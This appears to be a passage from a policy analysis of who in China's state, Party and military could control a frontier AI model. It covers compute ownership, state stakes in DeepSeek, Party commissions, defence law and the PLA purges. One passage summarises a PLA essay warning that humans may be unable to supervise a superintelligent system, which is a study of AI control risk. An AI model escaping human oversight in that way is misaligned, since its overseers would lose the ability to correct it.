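The NDRC can plan a network without owning the computers in it. Wuhan, one of the better-documented cities, has several operators. Hannas and colleagues describe these centres, with capacity in petaflops (one petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second):

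- The Wuhan AI Computing Center, in one of the city's development zones, had 400 petaflops by September 2024. It hosts Zidong Taichu, a large model that Huawei developed with the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and a local institute.
- The Wuhan Supercomputing Center, next door, serves high-tech fields such as aerospace, genome sequencing and national defence.
- China Telecom has run a centre in the city since January 2024.
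- China Mobile has another, with a claimed capacity of 1,500 petaflops.

On those figures, the state telecom operator has nearly four times the capacity of the AI Computing Center. Forecasts for the whole city reached 30,000 petaflops for 2025, far more than the listed centres provide. Such totals are a poor guide to who could train a frontier model, because training needs thousands of similar chips working together, and a city's total may include many small or unsuitable machines.

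No public register shows who owns China's largest training clusters, but they probably belong to internet companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which can afford to buy chips in bulk and run enough services to use them fully. The telecom operators are probably the largest state owners. Local governments back many smaller centres, which mostly serve nearby firms and researchers. Smaller developers often rent computing power, and some, such as Moonshot, rent it abroad.

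If this account is right, a state body that wanted to train a frontier model on its own machines would turn first to the telecom operators, which answer to the civilian side of the Party-state.

### What a state shareholding buys

Analysts disagree about how much control state money brings. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi’s ‘New National System’* argues that private AI companies increasingly have public obligations. In June 2025 MIIT's leaders promised more computing power, tax incentives and capital for AI. According to the article, companies that want such support must follow the Party's priorities, and those in major state projects must contribute intellectual property to national pools. These demands could be a heavy burden for a company that depends on the state, but they give the state much less control over one that can raise 100 billion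 yuan elsewhere.

Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, describe a looser relationship. They examined 15 companies that MOST had named as AI "national champions" between 2017 and 2019, and found that state investors owned an average of 6.17 percent. Ten had no state equity. The list is too old to include DeepSeek or Moonshot, and the figures generally cover only parent companies, so they can miss state stakes in subsidiaries.

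Those stakes can carry unusual rights. A golden share is a small holding, often just 1 percent, that may carry a board seat or a veto over investments and senior appointments. The China Internet Investment Fund, which the CAC controls, has bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent. These purchases are the clearest case of a small investment buying formal power. But the rights apply only to the subsidiary that issued the share, which may have nothing to do with the group's AI laboratory.

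An investor with an ordinary minority stake can also negotiate a board seat. A China Mobile subsidiary agreed to buy 15 percent of the speech-technology company iFlytek, a holding that later fell to about 12 percent. The deal gave the subsidiary a seat on the board and another on a committee that advises on strategy, major investments and research. The subsidiary promised not to raise its stake without the consent of iFlytek's controlling shareholders. China Mobile can therefore learn much about iFlytek's plans and argue against them, but it cannot order the company to hand over a model.

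Other forms of support give the state only influence. Cheng and Lim describe local governments steering AI companies with subsidies, tax relief and land, which a company might lose if it displeased officials. Founders such as Tencent's Pony Ma and Baidu's Robin Li have also held positions in national political bodies. These ties make it harder for a company to refuse an official request, even if the state owns no shares in it.

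### DeepSeek's new shareholders

DeepSeek's hedge-fund parent paid for its early work, and state investors arrived only after it had become famous. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan in its first funding round, despite earlier speculation that the Big Fund would lead. A source cited in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) said this would keep Liang in charge of the company's direction.

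Details of the shareholdings are scarce. Some of the best evidence on the first round came from Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker, which told the stock exchange that a fund it had invested in had paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265 percent stake in DeepSeek. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) used these figures to value the whole company at about 351 billion yuan.

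DeepSeek's second funding round brought in more state money. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions took part. According to November registration records described by Yicai Global, the new investors hold their shares through a single partnership, which owns 17.3 percent of DeepSeek. China Mobile supplied about 7.7 percent of the money, or roughly 8 billion yuan, giving it an indirect stake of 1.3 percent. China Telecom also invested.

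Under Chinese company law, shareholders with more than a third of the votes can block changes to a company's articles. The whole partnership, including private investors such as Tencent, has about half that share. Together with the outside investors from June, it would probably have around a quarter of the votes. The investors may have negotiated special rights that the registration records don't show, but on the public evidence the state could not use its shares to force Liang to surrender a model or stop him from training one.

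Control over chip purchases gives officials more influence than shareholdings do. Reuters reported in January 2026 that DeepSeek had received approval to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, on conditions that the NDRC was still settling. An agency that sets such conditions can influence where a company puts its machines or how many Chinese chips it buys, without owning any shares. If DeepSeek comes to rely on China Mobile's and China Telecom's data centres, the two companies may also matter more to it as suppliers of computing power than as shareholders.

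Withholding chips mainly affects future models. DeepSeek trained V3, the model behind its early 2025 breakthrough, on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia chips, according to its technical report. A ministry could delay a successor by refusing the company new chips, but DeepSeek would still have the weights of its finished models and enough machines to run them. Officials would need a legal order or pressure on Liang himself to take those weights and machines.

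### Military spending

Nobody outside the Chinese government has a reliable figure for what the armed forces spend on AI. The official defence budget, about 1.78 trillion yuan in 2025, does not list AI spending separately. The best-known outside estimate comes from researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who in 2021 used public purchase contracts to put the spending at between $1.6 billion and $2.7 billion a year. Even the higher figure is about a sixth of what DeepSeek raised in autumn 2026.

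The estimate predates ChatGPT, and current spending could be several times higher. It omits secret contracts, and the total also depends on what counts as AI. A drone that recognises targets might be counted as an aircraft, an AI system or some of each. When a defence project uses the Wuhan Supercomputing Center, the cost of building the machines may never appear in a military account, because they belong to a centre that also sequences genomes.

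## Which Party commissions stand above the ministries?

The ministries and agencies that regulate and fund AI answer to the Party's central commissions. The two commissions closest to AI are the cyberspace commission, chaired by Cai Qi, and the science and technology commission, chaired by Ding Xuexiang. Xi chairs the commissions for the economy and for national security. He also founded a fifth commission in 2017 to connect civilian industry with the army, but Beijing has hardly mentioned it in public for years.

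Beijing rarely publishes full membership lists, so the last column of this table is partly inference.

| Commission | Chair | Office | Known part in AI | Military officers as members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission | Cai Qi | CAC | Oversees AI regulation | Two generals in 2014, no later list |
| Central Science and Technology Commission | Ding Xuexiang | MOST | Chooses major research projects, plans national laboratories | Unknown |
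| Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission | Xi Jinping | Separate office under He Lifeng | Indirect, through economic policy | None known |
| Central National Security Commission | Xi Jinping | Separate office under Cai Qi | Called for better AI security in 2023 | Probable |
| Central Commission for Integrated Military and Civilian Development | Xi Jinping | Separate office under the executive vice premier | Took part in the 2017 national AI plan | Almost certain |

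### From a ministry's draft to a Party decision

Commission members have other full-time posts, so each commission has an office that prepares its meetings and carries out its decisions. Some of these offices are separate Party bodies, but for the cyberspace and science commissions, an existing agency or ministry serves as the office.

Suppose the CAC wanted to make developers test frontier models for hacking skills. Its staff would draft a rule and consult the other agencies. If MIIT objected that the tests would slow down industry, neither could overrule the other, because Chinese bodies of equal rank cannot give each other orders. The dispute could then go up to the cyberspace commission, where the CAC would have an advantage because it prepares the papers the leaders read. If they agreed with the CAC, it would issue the rule as a regulator and enforce it.

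The commissions usually leave the details to the bodies below them. According to Sheehan, almost all of China's AI regulations have come from the ministries, the CAC and the NDRC, while the bodies above them give political direction and approval. In the example, Cai and his colleagues would decide whether developers had to take a test, and the CAC would choose the pass mark.

The CAC sometimes signs documents under its Party name. *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission as an author alongside MIIT.

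### The commissions for cyberspace and science

Xi set up the cyberspace commission in 2014, at first as a less formal "leading group", and became its chair. Asia Society's *Technology* (2024), a guide to the field's institutions, says he reportedly handed the chair to Cai in 2023. Cai ranks fifth in the Politburo Standing Committee and runs the Party's General Office, which makes him Xi's chief of staff. Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the CAC, also directs the commission's office and is a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department.

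Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap* (2026), an analysis of the planned AI talks between the US and China, predicts that the CAC's assessments of AI threats will reach the leadership quickly because Cai sits above the CAC. If the CAC's testers found that a model was far more dangerous than expected, they might need to convince only Zhuang and Cai before their warning reached Xi.

In 2014, this commission's members included Fan Changlong, then a vice-chairman of the CMC, and Fang Fenghui, then the PLA's chief of general staff. It isn't clear whether their successors have seats. Even if they do, membership would let them argue about internet policy but wouldn't give the commission any command over troops.

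The science and technology commission dates from the reorganisation of March 2023, which moved much of science policy from the State Council to the Party. CSET's *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* (2023), a translation of the official plan, lists the commission's duties. The commission decides on national research tasks and major projects, and coordinates national laboratories. It also coordinates military and civilian science and technology. Four older leading groups on science, including one for building national laboratories, closed when the commission was created.

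MOST became the new commission's office, and observers disagree about whether the ministry gained or lost influence. The Diplomat's *The Party Rules* (2023) says the ministry was relegated to administrative work for the commission, which took over its strategic planning. Asia Society, in its 2024 guide, expects MOST to gain influence from hosting the office. The ministry gave up responsibility for farming technology, high-tech industry and the recruitment of foreign experts, but it kept national laboratories and major research projects. People in China have told Sheehan that MOST is now supposed to resemble the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, although MOST has more say over funding.

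For frontier AI, the change looks more like a gain for MOST. It kept the work most relevant to a state research project and acquired direct access to a member of the Standing Committee. However, the leaders on the commission make the final decisions.

For more than a year, the public did not know who those leaders were. State media first revealed Ding's role in June 2024, in a report on a speech he gave to scientists, according to Zheng's *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology body*. Zheng saw the appointment as a sign that Xi was delegating more power. Ding still held the post in January 2026, when he spoke at a national science conference covered in Xinhua's *Senior Chinese official urges steady, sustained sci-tech progress* (2026). That April, he called for self-reliance in AI as well as international cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice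 premier stresses AI self-reliance, open cooperation* (2026).

According to Asia Society's 2026 roadmap, the commission helps coordinate state programmes in AI, chips and data infrastructure. It also picks out local policy experiments and spreads the successful ones through MOST and the provincial Party committees.

### The commissions for the economy and national security

The Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission has no well-documented role in AI. Xi chairs it, Premier Li Qiang is his deputy, and Vice Premier He Lifeng runs its office. It matters mainly because of He, who was a vice-chair and then the chair of the NDRC between 2014 and 2022. Sheehan also considers him the logical Chinese lead for the AI dialogue that Beijing and Washington agreed to start in May 2026, because he already negotiates with the US Treasury secretary.

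The Central National Security Commission is even more secretive. Xi chairs it and Cai directs its office. In May 2023 it called for better security governance of data and AI, one of the few times its public statements have mentioned AI. Its remit covers military as well as domestic security, so senior military officers probably attend. The commission would be a natural place to discuss a model that could break into foreign networks or help someone plan a coup, but nothing public suggests that it has its own AI engineers to build or run one.

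### The NDRC as unofficial coordinator

None of these commissions is publicly responsible for AI policy as a whole. The NDRC comes closest, since Sheehan says it received an unpublicised coordinating role after ChatGPT's debut. How the coordination works is unclear. Sheehan has heard that an NDRC vice-chair leads a working group drawn from across the government, but he could not confirm this and does not know how effective it is.

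Asia Society's 2026 roadmap mentions a reported leading group on the semiconductor industry, with an office at the NDRC and a separate organisation for AI. Huang Ru, a microelectronics expert and NDRC vice-chair, manages the AI side. Asia Society describes the work as mostly about supply chains, hardware and computing infrastructure, along with coordination between agencies. This may be part of the arrangement that Sheehan heard about. If so, China's AI coordination is closely tied to chip policy.

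Official documents are consistent with a coordinating role for the NDRC. In July 2026 the NDRC and other departments issued an action plan for international cooperation on AI, which covers computing power, data and open-source development, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). The NDRC's name on the plan shows that it helped bring the departments together, but not that it could have overruled one that refused.

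The coordinator also has several superiors. Ding's State Council portfolio includes the NDRC, but He Lifeng's protégé Zheng Shanjie runs it, and both vice premiers work under Li Qiang. Sheehan says he doesn't know how these overlapping ties affect the NDRC. They could help it get the attention of whichever leader it needs, or leave it unable to act if Ding and He wanted different things.

Beijing does not appear to have announced a single central body for AI in 2026, but some local governments have set up their own. Xinhua (2025) reported that Guangzhou's Haizhu District opened an AI development bureau on 28 December 2025, the first independent district-level department of its kind. Its stated purposes include overcoming fragmented management. A district bureau that helps local companies is very different from a national authority, although Beijing often tries out new institutions locally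 first.

Asia Society's roadmap says the new dialogue with Washington could push China to concentrate model testing in fewer organisations. That would give China a clearer counterpart to CAISI, the American testing centre, but it would not settle who controls a model after the tests.

### Does any body join civilian and military AI?

Xi created the Central Commission for Integrated Military and Civilian Development in January 2017 to direct military-civil fusion, the policy of having civilian industry and research serve military needs and vice versa. Earlier efforts had run into bureaucratic obstacles. *Civil-Military Integration and PLA Reforms*, a chapter published by the US National Defense University's press, called the commission a credible way to resolve some of the most entrenched ones.

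The commission's leaders were more senior than those of the groups it replaced. According to Asia Society's 2024 guide, Xi's deputies are the premier, the executive vice premier and the first secretary of the Party's Secretariat. The executive vice premier also heads the commission's office, where an official of ministerial rank manages the daily work. The commission had an official role in the 2017 national AI plan. In a 2017 article summarised in Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot*, Elsa Kania took this as confirmation that the PLA was involved in the plan.

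The 2023 reorganisation left the commission in place but gave some of its responsibilities to the new science commission. Both now have a claim to coordinate military and civilian technology, and the published plan does not specify how they divide the work. Perhaps the science commission handles research, while the older commission handles industry, infrastructure and mobilisation for war.

By then military-civil fusion had almost disappeared from official language. Xi seems to have last used the term in public in 2019. In 2020 Washington cited the policy when it restricted visas for some Chinese students and American investment in companies that support the PLA. The five-year plans of 2021 and 2026 do not mention it. QOSHE's *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a repost of a 2026 article from The Diplomat, argues that Beijing hid the policy rather than abandoning it. The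 Party's charter still included it after the 2022 revision, and public references to the central commission's office continued until at least that year. Shandong's provincial office was still operating in 2025.

City accounts support this argument. According to its 2023 accounts, Shenzhen's office, 中共深圳市委军民融合发展委员会办公室, coordinates military-civil fusion throughout the city and also serves as the local office for defence industry, mobilisation and civil air defence. In the 2023 accounts of Shanghai's office, 中共上海市委军民融合发展委员会办公室, the "main functions" section contains only the word "omitted".

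The policy also seems to have a new name. Tobin, Goldman and Kurata (2025), in *System by Design*, trace a shift since about 2017 towards the phrase "national strategic system and capabilities", which covers the mobilisation of all state resources for national goals. They warn against reading the new wording as a loss of interest. The 2026 five-year plan, which has a section on coordination between the military and civilian sides, also suggests continued interest. The Jamestown Foundation's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* notes that the plan discusses for the first time how the armed forces submit their requirements.

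The commission therefore probably still exists, and new senior officials have continued to join its office, most recently in April 2025. It is harder to tell whether the leaders on it still meet or have ever discussed a frontier model.

Ding is the executive vice premier. If the arrangement that Asia Society described in 2024 still holds, he heads this office, chairs the science commission and oversees the NDRC. That would make him better placed than anyone else below Xi to bring the two sides together. He could learn what the army wanted from AI, fund a laboratory to build it and press the NDRC to find the chips. But he is not in the military chain of command, so he could not order a general to use the finished model or forbid its use.

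### A national project, or an agenda with no owner?

Jamestown Foundation analysts think the system is becoming more centralised. The foundation's 2025 study calls AGI a top-priority project within the Party's technology planning. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI development should make full use of the "new national system", a method of concentrating resources that officials credit for progress in chips, Covid vaccines and lunar exploration.

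A secret AI project would fit easily into this structure. The science commission already chooses national research projects and has a ministry to administer them. It also kept its chairman's name out of the news for 15 months. The Party has a precedent as well, since a small committee of leaders directed China's nuclear weapons programme.

Asia Society's 2026 roadmap gives nearly the opposite account. It calls China's AI governance "fragmented by design" and argues that since the 2022 Party congress Xi has balanced senior leaders' portfolios and given none of them the whole AI agenda. Cai has regulation, Ding has research, and He has trade talks and finance. Zhang Guoqing, another vice premier, oversees industry through MIIT and the agency that supervises state-owned companies. Xi has a reason to prefer this arrangement, because a subordinate who controlled a decisive model could become a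 rival.

The public evidence favours Asia Society's account. When MIIT turned Xi's 2025 instructions into a programme, it promised better datasets, technical standards and faster use of large models in factories, according to the Jamestown Foundation. These are ordinary tools of industrial policy. A project to build one decisive model would probably have to gather chips and engineers from rival companies in one place, yet DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba still develop their models separately. A small secret project could exist alongside them, but it would struggle to overtake them without hiring many of their best people, which colleagues and investors would notice.

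Xi could end this dispersal quickly, though. He chairs three of the five commissions, and close allies chair the other two. He could hand Ding or Cai a model-building project at a single meeting, without a new law or a public announcement. To involve the PLA, he would have to use his authority as CMC chairman, which neither Ding nor Cai shares.

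## What does the Central Military Commission control, and what state is it in?

The CMC commands China's armed forces, chooses their weapons and writes the security rules for their networks. Of the five powers over a model, it firmly holds only the power to order use, and that power covers only the armed forces. Only two of the commission's seven members from 2022 remain: Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a general who spent his career investigating other officers.

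### The parts that touch AI

*The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) counts 15 departments, offices and commissions under the CMC, and a Joint Operations Command Center. The armed services and the main military academies also answer to the CMC. The table lists the parts most likely to deal with frontier AI. The last column is a guess based on each part's ordinary work.

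| Body | Ordinary work | Likely interest in a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Science and Technology Commission | Advises on new technology and funds early research | Recognising a breakthrough and paying for experiments |
| Equipment Development Department | Plans and oversees weapons development and purchases | Writing requirements and contracts |
| Joint Staff Department | Plans operations and joint training | Planning campaigns |
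| Information Support Force | Runs military networks and data systems | Hosting the model |
| Cyberspace Force | Attacks and defends computer networks | Finding flaws in foreign systems |
| Aerospace Force | Operates military satellites | Reading images and tracking ships |
| National University of Defence Technology | Trains engineers and builds supercomputers | Adapting or training models |
| Academy of Military Sciences | Studies doctrine and military technology, including AI | Working out how to fight with it |
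| National Defence University | Educates senior commanders | Running war games |

The three forces in the table date from April 2024, when Xi dissolved the Strategic Support Force, which had handled space, cyber and network operations together since the end of 2015. If the imaginary Shenzhen company's model reached the PLA, the Information Support Force would be the natural choice to store the weights, while the Cyberspace Force would probably have the most use for them. The CMC could settle a dispute between the two with an order.

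Officers responsible for new technology have little say on the commission. Since 2017 its ordinary members have been the defence minister and the heads of joint staff, political work and discipline inspection. The general in charge of equipment lost his seat that year, and the head of the Science and Technology Commission does not have one. Two former equipment chiefs, Zhang Youxia and Li Shangfu, held other posts on the commission formed in 2022, but Xi has purged both.

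The academies are still changing to suit new technology. In October 2026 the defence ministry announced a reorganisation that includes colleges for unmanned and intelligent engineering, according to *PLA Watch #27*, an Asia Society newsletter. Morris, M’Ba and Ho (2026), who wrote it, see the change as continued investment in people who can operate such systems.

### The chairman decides

Under the chairman responsibility system, the CMC's chairman makes its decisions. The other members advise him but cannot outvote him. China's constitution contains this principle, and the Party added it to its charter in 2017. The premier has comparable authority inside the State Council, but he answers to Xi as Party leader.

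Suppose the Cyberspace Force wanted to use the Shenzhen model to attack a foreign power grid. The proposal would probably go to the Joint Staff Department for study and then to the vice-chairmen, who would send Xi a recommendation. He could approve or reject the attack even if every other commission member disagreed with him.

The rule is older than Xi, but he has enforced it much more strictly than his predecessor, Hu Jintao. Many analysts think Hu left most military business to his two vice-chairmen, Guo Boxiong and Xu Caihou. Xi purged both men in his first five years. Besides his political title, Xi holds an operational one, commander-in-chief of the Joint Operations Command Center, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *China's Updated National Defense Law*. When Zhang Youxia fell from power in 2026, the military newspaper PLA Daily accused him and a colleague of having "seriously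 trampled on and undermined" the chairman's authority, as Lin and colleagues report.

The system makes the CMC's power to order the use of AI largely Xi's own, but it doesn't determine how much of that power he would delegate. A leader can reserve the decision to fire a nuclear missile for himself because he expects to make it rarely or never. A general-purpose model, by contrast, might answer thousands of questions a day for planners, hackers and weapons designers. Xi could approve major operations and set limits on the rest, but officers below him would decide most of what the model did.

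### How the law divides defence

The legislature revised the National Defence Law in December 2020, and the new text took effect on 1 January 2021. JURIST's *China amended national defense law takes effect* (2021) reported that the CMC would now have overall responsibility for defence activities, a role it had earlier shared with the State Council. The law itself does not go that far. In the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020), the main provisions are these:

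- Article 14 gives the State Council the leadership of defence research and production, the administration of defence spending and assets, and economic mobilisation.
- Article 15 gives the CMC command of all the armed forces, along with military strategy, personnel and the choice of weapons. It works with the State Council on research, production and money.
- Article 16 consists of one sentence, which establishes the chairman responsibility system.
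- Article 17 requires the State Council and the CMC to set up a mechanism for resolving major defence issues together.

The State Council did lose some powers. The earlier version of the law, the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defence* (2009), gave it responsibility for defence education and a share in running the reserves and the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. None of these is on the 2020 list, but research and production, the items most relevant to AI, still are.

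If the CMC decided that the armed forces needed a decisive model, it could therefore write the requirement and put the model into its equipment plans. The State Council's ministries would still lead the research, and the two sides would jointly manage the funding. Article 17 doesn't specify which side prevails if they disagree, so the dispute would go up to Xi or a Party commission.

Article 31 could support a larger military claim, because it puts the CMC in charge of defending China's borders, seas, airspace and "other critical security domains". Article 30, in the National People's Congress text, names outer space, electromagnetic space and cyberspace as such domains. If a model's main strategic value lay in hacking, the CMC could argue that the model was part of the defence of cyberspace and so came under its leadership. The CAC and the police could reply that Article 31 also requires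 civilian bodies to do their own part of this work. The CMC could use the clause to argue for a say over the model, but it would be a weak basis for taking the model from a company. China's mobilisation and requisition laws are more direct tools for that.

### Military networks and data

Civilian law lets the military make its own rules for securing its networks and data. Article 79 of the Cybersecurity Law, in CSET's translation, has the CMC regulate the security of military networks separately. Older commentaries cite this clause as Article 78. The number changed with the January 2026 amendment, which added a new Article 20 on AI, as the Library of Congress' *China* (2026) describes. Article 54 of the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, similarly leaves the protection of military data to the CMC but requires the commission's measures to accord with the law.

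These exemptions depend on where a model runs and whose data it handles. The CAC's rules cover the Shenzhen company's public chatbot. If the Information Support Force runs an identical copy on its own servers, the CMC's security rules apply instead. The CAC has no filing to review for that copy, so it might know the model well without knowing how the military uses it.

The boundary is less clear when military work is done on civilian computers. A military unit might rent capacity from China Telecom, or a university might run a model on army data in its own laboratory. The Cybersecurity Law defines "network" and "network operator" but not "military network", so it doesn't settle which rules would apply. The exemptions keep civilian inspectors away from a model that the PLA already has, but they don't help the PLA acquire one.

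### What the military wants from AI

Xi's most recent major statement on military AI came on 30 July 2026, at a Politburo study session before the PLA's anniversary. He called on the armed forces to make more use of unmanned intelligent technologies, develop their networked information systems and "gradually build an intelligent military system" (Varma, 2026, *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*). He said combat capability would be the test of whether modernisation was working. His focus seems to be on drones, sensors and connected command systems more than on a single very powerful model. The word "gradually" also suggests that he does not expect one technical breakthrough to be decisive soon.

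Some military writers have considered that possibility. In January 2025 the PLA Daily published a full-page essay on war and artificial general intelligence (AGI) by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defence University. Hu, a professor and former major general, was the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer war-gaming system. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", so many official references to it are ambiguous. Rong and Hu avoid this ambiguity by using the English abbreviation.

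They argue that AGI would do more than improve existing weapons, because it would speed up scientific progress itself. They also expect it to be dangerous to those who use it:

- Better predictions might prevent some wars that begin with a miscalculation, but could also make leaders overconfident.
- If AGI favours the attacker, each side has a reason to strike first.
- A country that refuses to let AGI fire weapons loses much of its value as a deterrent, but a country that allows it hands decisions over life and death to a machine.
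- Humans may be unable to supervise a system more intelligent than themselves.

Rong and Hu conclude that AI must stay under human control and that China should guard against a surprise attack by an enemy's AGI. They don't discuss which Chinese organisation should build or keep such a system. The essay's publication in the CMC's newspaper shows that the idea of decisive AI has at least reached the army's senior teachers and editors, but it is much weaker evidence of a plan. Later PLA writing was mostly about practical matters, such as using DeepSeek's models and connecting command systems.

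PLA Daily has been far more consistent about who should be in charge. For *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026), Jaehwan Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, collected more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles from January 2018 to June 2026. He used Chinese keywords to select about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or Party control, then searched their full text for combinations of words and nearby phrases. He counted an article as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly left the final decision, or responsibility for it, with a human commander. Forty-five articles did so in 2018 and 153 in 2025.

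That 3.4-fold rise in the assurance about human commanders was only a little faster than the growth in the paper's related coverage of AI. Over the same period, articles that mentioned AI at all rose from 967 to 2,513, and those linking AI to command roughly tripled. Lim warns that the method counts how often the paper uses certain wording and cannot replace a close reading of each article. The counts also come from an official newspaper, so they are not evidence of what officers privately believe. They do show that the military has kept repeating the assurance in public while becoming more enthusiastic about AI.

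The usual justification for leaving the final decision to a human is professional, that only a human can bear responsibility for a war. Articles that argue in operational terms outnumber those that argue from Party control by more than 20 to one. For the most important decisions, however, both arguments give the final say to the CMC chairman, who is at the top of the chain of command and is also the Party's leader.

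Lim thinks the purges and the military's turn to AI are connected because Xi distrusts his commanders and hopes AI will make up for the experience lost in the purges. Analysts of PLA procurement records had already suggested that Beijing might want AI to compensate for weak officers. The theory is plausible for software that helps staff officers plan, but it is hard to test. The PLA was already writing a lot about AI in 2018, years before the current purges, and other armed forces that have not lost their high command are buying similar tools.

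His argument about data is more persuasive. A planning system depends on reports about how many units are ready and what supplies they have. If officers exaggerate because they have seen their superiors disappear, the software will work from false figures. In discipline rules issued at the end of 2025, the CMC warned against fabricated training results, so the leadership knows that some officers cheat. The PLA Daily ran 77 articles linking data quality to AI in 2025 alone, but Lim found none that connected bad military data with the pressure of the purges. It seems more likely that the paper's writers could not publish this connection than that none of them had thought of it.

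A frontier model from a civilian company would be less affected by this problem, because it would learn to write code or design materials from data that has little to do with the PLA's readiness reports. The false figures would matter when officers connected the model to military records and asked it whether an invasion would succeed.

### From seven members to two

The current round of purges reached the CMC in 2023. Center for China Analysis' *IBB Elite Politics* (2026) gives the order in which CMC members were purged up to January 2026.

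- **October 2023:** Li Shangfu, the defence minister.
- **November 2024:** Miao Hua, who ran the Political Work Department and so had great influence over promotions.
- **October 2025:** He Weidong, one of the two vice-chairmen. Zhang Shengmin, the discipline chief, became a vice-chairman the same month.
- **24 January 2026:** The authorities announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, chief of the Joint Staff Department.
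- **28 August 2026:** China removed both from the state commission, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026).
- **21 September 2026:** The Politburo approved the CMC's reports on the two cases, and the Party and the military expelled both men, according to China Military's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026).
- **26–29 October 2026:** The Central Committee held its fifth plenum, or full meeting. It ratified the expulsion of 16 senior officers, including Zhang Youxia and Liu, and promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, as Morris and colleagues describe.

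The official reasons are corruption and disloyalty. Some analysts believe Zhang Youxia and Liu also disagreed with Xi about how quickly the PLA could modernise, but there is no public proof. Zhang Youxia was the most senior officer with combat experience, from the 1979 war with Vietnam, and his family had long been close to Xi's. His fall suggests that neither a long friendship with Xi nor professional standing protects a general.

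Morris and colleagues doubt that the campaign will end with the latest dismissals. The plenum's communiqué could suggest that the worst is over, since it credited Xi's leadership with removing "serious dangers hidden within the Party, the state, and the military" (Xinhua, *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee*, 2026).

Xi has started to fill posts below the commission. On 3 July he promoted Wang Gang, the air force commander, and Zhang Shuguang, the new head of the CMC's anti-corruption body, to full general, according to AsiaOne's *China's Xi taps new military anti-graft chief, promotes 2 generals* (2026). ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) described Zhang Shengmin on 29 October as the commission's only member besides Xi, and Beijing does not appear to have announced any appointment to the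 five empty seats since. James Char, a Singapore-based scholar quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026), expects them to stay empty until the Party congress in late 2027.

The losses go far below the top. Lin and colleagues found that Beijing had officially purged 36 generals and lieutenant generals between 2022 and February 2026. Another 65 were missing or possibly purged, a judgement based mainly on their absence from meetings they should have attended. Of 52 key positions, only 11 had a permanent holder. Acting officers filled 23, another 12 appeared vacant, and the researchers had no information about the other six. Analysts told The Straits Times in September that dozens of second-line officers had since moved into key posts, so some of those gaps have closed.

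The purges have done more damage to the staff who would plan a military campaign around a frontier model than to the forces best placed to run the model or hack with it. The Joint Staff Department, which would do that planning, was the hardest hit of the CMC's own departments, and its chief and four deputies are gone or probably gone. By February the Cyberspace Force had kept its leaders, and the Information Support and Aerospace Forces still had their commanders, although the Information Support Force had probably lost its political commissar.

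The PLA's ordinary operations have continued, but Lin and colleagues found more trouble in complicated ones. In 2024 the PLA began large exercises around Taiwan within three or four days of an event that angered Beijing, while in 2025 it took 19 days on one occasion and 12 on another. Bringing an unfamiliar AI system into several services at once would be more like a complicated exercise than a routine patrol, so the PLA might take a long time to use a decisive model well after receiving it.

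### A weaker commission, or a more obedient one?

The empty seats have reduced the military's influence inside the Party. Officers have held around 20 percent of the seats on the Central Committee since 1987, according to The Strategist's *CCP’s Fourth Plenum did little to ease China’s internal military turmoil*. At the plenum of October 2025, eight senior generals lost their places. The Party replaced civilians but announced no officers to fill the military's vacancies. According to the article, this is more a decline in the army's political influence than a gain in Party control. The Politburo had two generals when it took office in 2022 and now has one.

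This would matter if the CMC had to compete for a frontier model. Civilian agencies fought in 2024 over an AI safety institute, which was far less important. Cai Qi could speak for the regulators and Ding Xuexiang for the research system. Zhang Shengmin would speak for the uniformed military, but he ranks below both men and has never commanded troops in the field. He could call on technical staff, but acting department heads would be taking a risk if they pressed for major new powers just after their predecessors were removed for gathering too much influence.

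Other analysts think the commission now does what Xi wants. The Strategist's *Xi’s latest moves show corruption is still a big military problem* argues that he is breaking up the old political-work hierarchy, which controlled promotions, and putting the discipline inspectors in charge, and that his control of the army is unshakable. Char also expects Xi to keep his decisive influence over military affairs, and with it his dominance of the Party. Lim suggests that Xi may have left the commission unfilled because he accepts weaker readiness in exchange for loyalty, or because he sees the body as increasingly ceremonial now that authority already runs through him and his personal staff. Lim wrote in August that a single plenum would be enough to fill the seats, but Xi left them empty at the October plenum.

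These readings are compatible, because a body can lose influence in committee and become easier for its chairman to use. The CMC is now less likely to win control of a frontier model through bureaucratic bargaining. But a decisive model would almost certainly reach Xi himself, and he could assign it to the generals even if they had not won the argument for it. The chairman responsibility system lets him do this without a vote from the commission, so its empty seats would not stop him.

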